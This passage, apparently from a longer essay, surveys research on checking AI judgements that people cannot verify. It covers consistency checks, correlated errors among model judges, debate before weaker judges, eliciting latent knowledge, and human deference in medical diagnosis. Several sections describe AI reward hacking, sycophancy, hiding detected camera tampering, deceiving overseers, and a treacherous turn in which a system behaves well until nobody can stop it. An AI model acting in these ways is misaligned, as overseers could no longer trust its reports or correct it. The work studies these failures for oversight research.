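Suppose people have checked 1,000 of a system's answers and found no errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. You can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, but only for questions drawn from the same source as the 1,000.

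Suppose that a fifth of the questions you want to ask are harder ones that nobody can check, and that the system gets 30% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 6%, twenty times the limit you calculated, yet its record on the questions you checked is still perfect. Checking another million easy questions would not reveal the problem.

The way AI is trained is a reason to expect a gap like this. A comment on the forum post *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI can become superhuman where developers can give it plenty of data or feedback, as in games, mathematics and coding, but lags in areas such as philosophy and long-term strategy. Feedback usually requires answers that somebody can check, as does a track record, so track records tend to cover the kinds of question on which training works best.

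Researchers can study the problem by testing people who don't know the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a line of research called sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts with a model's help can match the judgement of experts. The experts' answers show whether the non-experts were right to accept what the model told them. But somebody still has to know the answers, so we can only extrapolate that a method would also work with a model that knows more than everyone.

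### Catching answers that contradict each other

Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by five has also won by one, so at least one forecast is wrong, and you can see this without knowing anything about the election.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general test. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then search for cases where a system's answers violate that relationship.

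Their clearest results come from Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns, in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. The program's ratings of a position and its rotated or mirrored version differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after Black made the move it recommended, its estimate fell to 0%. A novice can tell that one of those estimates is badly wrong. Letting the program search eight times as many positions made such failures only three to seven times rarer.

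The same method works where there is no better judge to consult. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the defendant's criminal record worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but in about one pair in nine the total was off by more than 20 percentage points.

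Later models do better on simple checks like these. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it tested. Harder checks still expose contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven leading models fit together as the laws of probability require. Two models were off by only about two percentage points on average, but three were persistently incoherent.

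Answers can be consistent and still wrong, like readings from a thermometer that is always five degrees too high. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how closely consistency and accuracy are related. They scored inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a forecaster's probabilities. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 when the team pooled all its checks. Part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

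Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the consistency checks they had been adjusted for, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several of these checks. A contradiction shows where to look for a mistake, but adjusting the numbers alone does not correct it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) instead went back to the model's reasoning whenever its forecasts clashed, which made them both more consistent and more accurate.

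AI judges can be consistent for equally unhelpful reasons. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra graded AI-written research submissions four times each and gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. With a stricter pass mark, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent, but only because it failed every submission.

### When several models agree

When people check one model's judgement by asking another model, agreement is strong evidence only if the two models' mistakes are independent. The same is true when a doctor and a machine agree.

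Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd, though that comes from earlier research on other questions. By the calculation used earlier for overlapping cues, three models with errors this correlated are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3 for three models, which by the same calculation is the upper limit for any number of equally correlated models.

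The correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share, because some events are unpredictable. Suppose two forecasters both give 50% for every coin toss. On each toss they are off by 0.5 in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is more direct evidence of a common bias. These are older models, and Spiro did not let them search for news.

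Luck is less of a problem when the items already have correct labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were right on 29% of the items and wrong on 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item in the whole set. Up to 15% of their unanimous verdicts could have been wrong.

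Choosing a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with programs built to make decisions and found that both tended to err in the same places. The consequences are worst when the system being tested is better than its judge. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, and underrates more accurate ones.

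Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give opposite answers, one must be wrong, so people know which question needs their attention. But *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) stresses that without an answer key, logical consistency is all that anyone can establish about the experts.

### Breaking a judgement into steps

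People may be able to check parts of a judgement even when they can't check the whole. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model split each question into smaller ones and proposed answers. People then answered the smaller questions on which the model had little confidence, and the model combined the results.

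Accuracy was higher than when people worked unaided, by 10 percentage points on questions that required looking up facts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 25 on questions about long texts. It was no higher on three sets of tasks about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

Small chances of error also add up. If a judgement depends on 100 steps and people have an independent 99% chance of being right about each, they have only a 37% chance of being right about all of them. Some steps are themselves judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about that, and uncertainty in one step may be correlated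 with uncertainty in others, which makes it hard to combine the steps into an overall verdict.

Questioning a model can in principle guarantee that false claims rarely get through. If each question has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, regardless of the earlier questions and answers, a false claim would survive ten questions only about once in 1,000 tries. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out guarantees of this kind. They depend on a known limit to how often a question fails to expose a false claim, and the limit has to hold even when the model's answers influence what the person asks next. That limit is hard to establish when nobody can check whether the claim is true.

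### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who could be a person or a weaker model. Each system has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

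*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. The team arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so the human scores below cannot be compared with the models' scores.

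| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large to be. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, did not improve. Debate clearly helped people, but they still chose the false statement 42% of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a vote weighted by how confident people were, accuracy reached 65.3%.

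Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments on programming problems and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge verified the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

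This is a serious limitation for patterns beyond human perception. If a critic objects that a blood vessel in a retinal photograph runs at an unusual angle, a doctor can measure the angle, but she has nothing to verify if the objection rests on a thousand weak cues.

Debate can also fail when the debaters know that a claim is false but cannot find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime and splits the claim into parts, each stating that no number in a certain range divides it. A quick test can reveal that the number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Both debaters then know that one of the parts is false, but the opponent cannot say which without finding a divisor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The paper's remedy is to let the opponent assign probabilities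 to the parts instead of having to find the false one.

Weak judges may do better with a less combative format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

These experiments use questions with known answers, and the gap in ability between judge and debater is usually modest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how success changes as the gap grows. It measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger side would normally be a 10-to-1 favourite, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, and less often against stronger systems.

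### Whether the system reports what it has detected

Besides being wrong, a system may detect a pattern and not report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses those predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The model must represent the tampering in some form to predict the footage correctly, but people see only the footage.

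The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions about what is really happening. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but two different ways of answering would fit all of them. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls one "direct translation", which turns what the model represents into terms that people understand. The other is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, so people can't supply the correct answers that would distinguish them. More cameras would help only until the planner found actions that made their footage misleading too.

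The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of cases with identical camera footage. In one case a diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator, a model that answers as a person watching the footage would, has to give the same answer in both cases, so researchers could reward a model for giving different answers. But different answers would show only that the model had used something besides the footage, and either answer could still be false.

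Training on human approval makes the problem worse. Suppose doctors grade a network's answers on 100 scans, ten of which show an early disease that the network can detect and the doctors can't. The network and the doctors are both right about the other 90. The doctors would approve 90 answers from a network that reports what it detects and all 100 from one that predicts what they would say, so training favours the second. A hospital could avoid this by training on which patients later fall ill, but some questions never produce an outcome to train on.

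*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that asking such a model whether it is honest would not help, because "yes" is the answer people are most likely to believe.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answers correct, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). As training went on, the weaker model approved more and more answers, while the share that were correct fell.

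Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But when the researchers did not limit the length of the critiques, the critic won on almost every problem by writing more. They could measure accuracy because mathematics problems have known answers. Kenton and colleagues note that without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

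Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers can measure it by pressuring an AI on questions whose answers they already know, as in the earlier experiments that planted a hint about an expert's opinion. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) suggests giving an AI evaluator both faulty and verified work and adding an unsupported appeal to authority. In its small chemistry demonstration, the AI did not give in. It found two errors that it had missed before the appeal and kept its correct calculation for the verified sample, though it also raised speculative doubts about that sample. Each condition ran only once, so the result is only weak evidence of how often AI gives in.

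Deception is harder for overseers to detect than ordinary error. On SHADE-Arena, the hardest of the deception tests used by Xu and colleagues, the human participants' majority answer was right 42% of the time, and GPT-5-mini's was right 58% of the time. Engels estimated that, at the same 400-point gap as for debate, oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles, and 10.0% of the time when the task was to find a flaw that a stronger system had hidden in a program. These figures measure how well overseers perform when a system is trying to deceive them, not how often systems in ordinary use try to do so.

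### Good conduct as evidence of good aims

A system's aims matter as well as its accuracy because it can forecast accurately and still act against the people who rely on it. One way to test its aims is to keep it in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that a system with hostile aims would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. He called this change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

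Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument about superintelligence to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that much suffering seems pointless and so probably is, and conclude that a good and all-powerful God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons we can't grasp, so we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so. Bostrom similarly holds that we can't infer that a superintelligence is benevolent from the fact that it seems so.

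Critics of sceptical theism object that if any suffering might serve a hidden purpose, a believer who finds an injured child can't know whether to help. Danaher sees a similar problem with Bostrom's position. A system clever enough to hide its aims could also hide its abilities, so a dangerous one might already exist. In 2015, his examples of systems that might be dangerous in this way were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that had won a television quiz.

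Danaher thinks this could lead to two conclusions. One is that the suspicion is absurd, like Hume's doubt that past sunrises give us reason to expect another, and that careful testing should reassure us as it does with other technology. The other is that the suspicion is right and people should stop developing AI altogether. He does not choose between them, but he notes a difference between God and a superintelligence that favours the second. If God made everything, everything we observe is evidence of God's intentions, whereas we would observe a superintelligence only in a contrived test.

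The comparison with the sunrise has a weakness, because the sun has no aims and cannot tell when someone is watching. Another reply is that AI's benefits justify the risk. Danaher answers that people can recognise a benefit when they experience it, but can't tell from that experience whether the system will do more good than harm in the long run.

Good conduct can be strong or worthless evidence of good aims, depending on how a system with bad aims would behave. Suppose you think good and bad aims are equally likely. A system with good aims passes every test, and one with bad aims has an independent 1% chance of failing each test. After 500 passes, the chance that the system has bad aims is below 1%. But if a system with bad aims would also pass every test, the chance is still 50%, however many tests you run.

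The argument therefore applies fully only to a system that can recognise every test and never slip up. A clean record is better evidence about a system without that ability, but it can't be applied to a more capable successor. Researchers can also look for evidence in a system's internal workings. Bostrom anticipated this too and suggested that a sufficiently clever system might disguise its thinking. That would take another ability, and the possibility that a future superintelligence might have it is weak evidence that a particular system in use today does.

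## What happens to people who defer to machines?

People who take advice from a machine usually do better than they would without it, but often worse than the machine alone. Few defer completely, and many can't tell which advice to reject. It is less clear whether they also lose their own skills, because the main studies of doctors have conflicting results.

### When people prefer a machine's advice

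Psychologists used to worry mainly that people deferred too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well past students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who watched or made forecasts learned the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

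The model beat the human forecasters in this study and in four similar ones. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Dietvorst and colleagues think people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route usually thinks little of it, but may stop trusting a satnav that does the same.

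Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible, because under Dietvorst's explanation, people can trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

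Later reviews suggest that whether people prefer AI depends heavily on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies of 82,078 people. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment (effect size 0.27). When either condition was missing, they preferred the human (effect size 0.50). This may be why patients often choose a human doctor over an AI that is better at spotting skin cancer, an example from MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025).

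Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled experiments on 76,142 consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, though attitudes were changing quickly. With an effect that small, if you compared one random person's rating of an AI with another's rating of a human, the AI's rating would be higher about 44% of the time.

People's opinion of an adviser is also a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30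 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment can't rule out that the chatbot reduced donations by as much as £10. But the chatbot may have had little influence because it rarely disagreed with anyone, so people could trust it without deferring to it. It endorsed what people were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

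When a machine disagrees with them, people tend to compromise. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, most participants moved towards the AI's recommendation but still gave considerable weight to their first choice. Two AI models sometimes gave different advice based on the same information, and a substantial part of that difference carried over into people's decisions. Those decisions therefore depended partly on which model people happened to consult, even though they deferred only partially.

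### Whether a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average effect sizes. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 |
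| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | 0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two would have done better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

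In one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time at both detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People were right about 55% of the reviews alone and about 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They were right about 81% of the birds alone and 90% with help, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

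If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, we estimate that when only one of the two was right, people chose the right answer about 60% of the time for reviews and 86% for birds. Always following the AI in those cases would have been right 69% of the time for reviews. People needed some skill at the task to benefit from making the final decision.

Vaccaro reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, so human involvement probably lowers accuracy more often than it did then. The results varied widely, though, and many came from artificial tasks. About 85% of the results came from tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, but the true effect could be zero.

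A person doesn't have to make the final choice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone. The doctors and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. A doctor who sees the machine's answer before forming her own may lose this benefit of independent judgements.

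### Doctors with good and bad advice

The best evidence that AI helps doctors comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common, so the radiologists had not saved time by missing more of them. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

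Doctors have benefited less from AI when diagnosing from a patient's whole story. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' reasoning about written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% on its own, according to Sánchez, so access to it did not make the doctors as accurate as it was.

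A newer experiment had a better result. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to some of the consultations and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. Doctors without the AI couldn't look anything up, which exaggerates its benefit compared with ordinary practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

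The AI ran in the background even when doctors couldn't see its suggestions, which allowed a fairer test of over-reliance. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, but doctors who hadn't seen it also did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the case misled them too. Only the 17-percentage-point difference could be due to the advice, and even that might be chance. Counting every shared mistake as over-reliance would therefore overstate the problem.

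Other researchers have planted mistakes in the AI's advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. That half scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

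Every group in that trial worked with AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

How much over-reliance matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time when working alone, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, they will be right 72.5% of the time and seem better off without AI. With a system that is right 90% of the time, they will be right 86.5% of the time. In this example, the advice helps if it is right more than 57% of the time. Relying too much on a good system can therefore do less harm than ignoring it.

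A warning can reduce the harm further. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the planted-error design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But doctors who follow the traffic light are deferring to other models about when to trust ChatGPT. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the traffic light probably works less well on a model's own errors than on errors that researchers have inserted.

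### Whether people lose skills they stop using

Colonoscopy offers an unusually direct test of whether doctors lose skill when they rely on AI. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can draw a box on the screen around a suspected polyp, a small growth that may become cancerous. Hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds a polyp, with or without the software.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Another change over the same period could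 have contributed to the drop, such as a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

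| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group was clearly better or worse after losing it. But the study could have missed a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the 2025 study. The less experienced doctors kept gaining practice for about two years, which could have hidden a loss, and some did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

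Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The first group may have got into the habit of waiting for a box to appear, which could fade once the boxes are gone. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used the software, which fits this explanation. Even a temporary habit would be dangerous if the software failed in the middle of a working day.

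To find out whether working with AI erodes doctors' skills, hospitals could randomly assign similar doctors to work with or without it for a year, then test both groups without it, immediately and again some months later. The result would matter even to a hospital that never plans to stop using AI. If people need skill at a task to recognise when the AI is wrong, doctors who lose that skill may keep checking its answers without catching its mistakes.

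### How displayed reasoning can create authority

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, published in November 2026 by Oliver Lack and colleagues, argues that showing users a language model's written reasoning can give a chatbot unearned authority. Users often see only a summary of that reasoning or a label such as "evaluating".

The argument is that displayed reasoning encourages people to see the system as something that can think, because it resembles human thought. This alone does not make them defer, since everyone knows people whose advice they would not take. But it makes the machine seem capable of judgement, and the machine's reputation for precision and superior intelligence then makes that judgement seem worth following. People may also assume that a system good at one task is good at related ones. Lack and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumonia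 in chest scans, which people may wrongly trust to diagnose rarer diseases.

They did not run an experiment, and they say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. The donation study also gives some reason for caution. The chatbot justified its recommendations far more often than human advisers did, and people trusted it more, but they did not donate differently.

In an earlier study that they cite, the explanations for an AI's medical advice sometimes contradicted established facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". People who expect machines to see hidden patterns can thus mistake an obvious error for insight.

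Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to explain their answers. That seems too broad, because an explanation can contain a factual claim that the user can check. A better test of their argument would give people the same answers with the reasoning shown, summarised or hidden. It would include some wrong answers and some questions outside the system's proven abilities. If showing the reasoning mainly made people accept the wrong answers, the case for their recommendation would be much stronger.

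### What deference may cost when the machine is right

So far, the harm has come from accepting wrong answers or losing the ability to recognise them. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that deference could harm people even if the machine were always right. They are concerned about practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, giving each consideration its proper weight.

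Aristotle thought that people live well by exercising the abilities that make them human, and that reasoning is the most distinctive of these. Eisikovits and Feldman infer that a judge who imposes the sentences an algorithm recommends, or a manager who lets an algorithm choose whom to hire, loses part of a good life. They add that judgement needs practice, so someone who stops making decisions at work may become worse at making them elsewhere, as a parent or a citizen.

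The second claim is a prediction that researchers could test, but the colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about it. Spotting a polyp mostly takes perception, so losing that skill would not show that a doctor had become less wise. The first claim, that making judgements is valuable in itself, doesn't depend on any loss of skill.

Eisikovits and Feldman consider a powerful objection: if an algorithm would treat people more fairly than a judge does, protecting people from the judge's unfair decisions matters more than the judge's personal development. Perhaps a wise judge would recognise this and let the algorithm decide. Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference also supports deferring to a superintelligence. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that people value more than better outcomes, and that society should at least discuss whether fairer decisions are worth the loss of a basic human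 ability.

The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku propose a compromise called "epistemic heed", in which we use our own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to a superintelligence's advice. We would work out our own answer, study the machine's answer and the reasons for it, compare the two and then decide. Tsai and Ku defend this extra work against the objection that it is wasteful if the machine is right anyway. They argue that people still walk and jog although faster ways to travel exist, because speed is not all they want.

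### When your judgement and the machine's conflict

The compromise works well when the two answers agree, or when studying the machine's reasons changes your mind, because you get both the right answer and the practice. It is difficult when you have studied everything and still think the machine is wrong.

Tsai and Ku say that you should take the machine's superior position seriously and tend to follow it when its superiority is evident. But they are discussing a perfect superintelligence, whose superiority would always be evident. If you follow it every time, you do what a supporter of full deference would do, after some extra thinking. If you sometimes follow your own judgement instead, you knowingly choose the answer that is more likely to be wrong. The compromise covers how to prepare for a decision, but not which of these to do.

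With a fallible machine, the choice measurably reduces the number of correct answers, by ten in the earlier example with 100 questions. To do better, you need a rule for recognising when the machine is likely to be wrong, such as when you know a fact that it lacks. That rule comes from the total evidence view, and epistemic heed adds nothing to it.

Epistemic heed also assumes that you can understand the machine's reasons. An eye doctor can't do this with a network that predicts a patient's sex from an image of the retina. If she has never learned any of the cues, her own judgement is little better than a coin toss, and practice alone won't improve it.

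A hospital could still keep most of the compromise's appeal if doctors recorded their own diagnosis first and then normally followed the machine, as suggested earlier. This takes time, which an emergency may not allow, but it gives doctors practice and feedback without exposing patients to their mistakes. Eisikovits and Feldman might object that practical wisdom concerns action, and that a judgement which almost never decides anything is only a rehearsal.

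Whether that objection should carry weight depends partly on who would be harmed by a mistake. Someone who chooses a career against a machine's advice mostly risks their own future, and may reasonably value having made the choice themselves. The comparison with jogging fits that case, since the jogger is the one who arrives late, but it doesn't fit a judge, whose mistakes while practising making decisions could put a defendant in prison for years.
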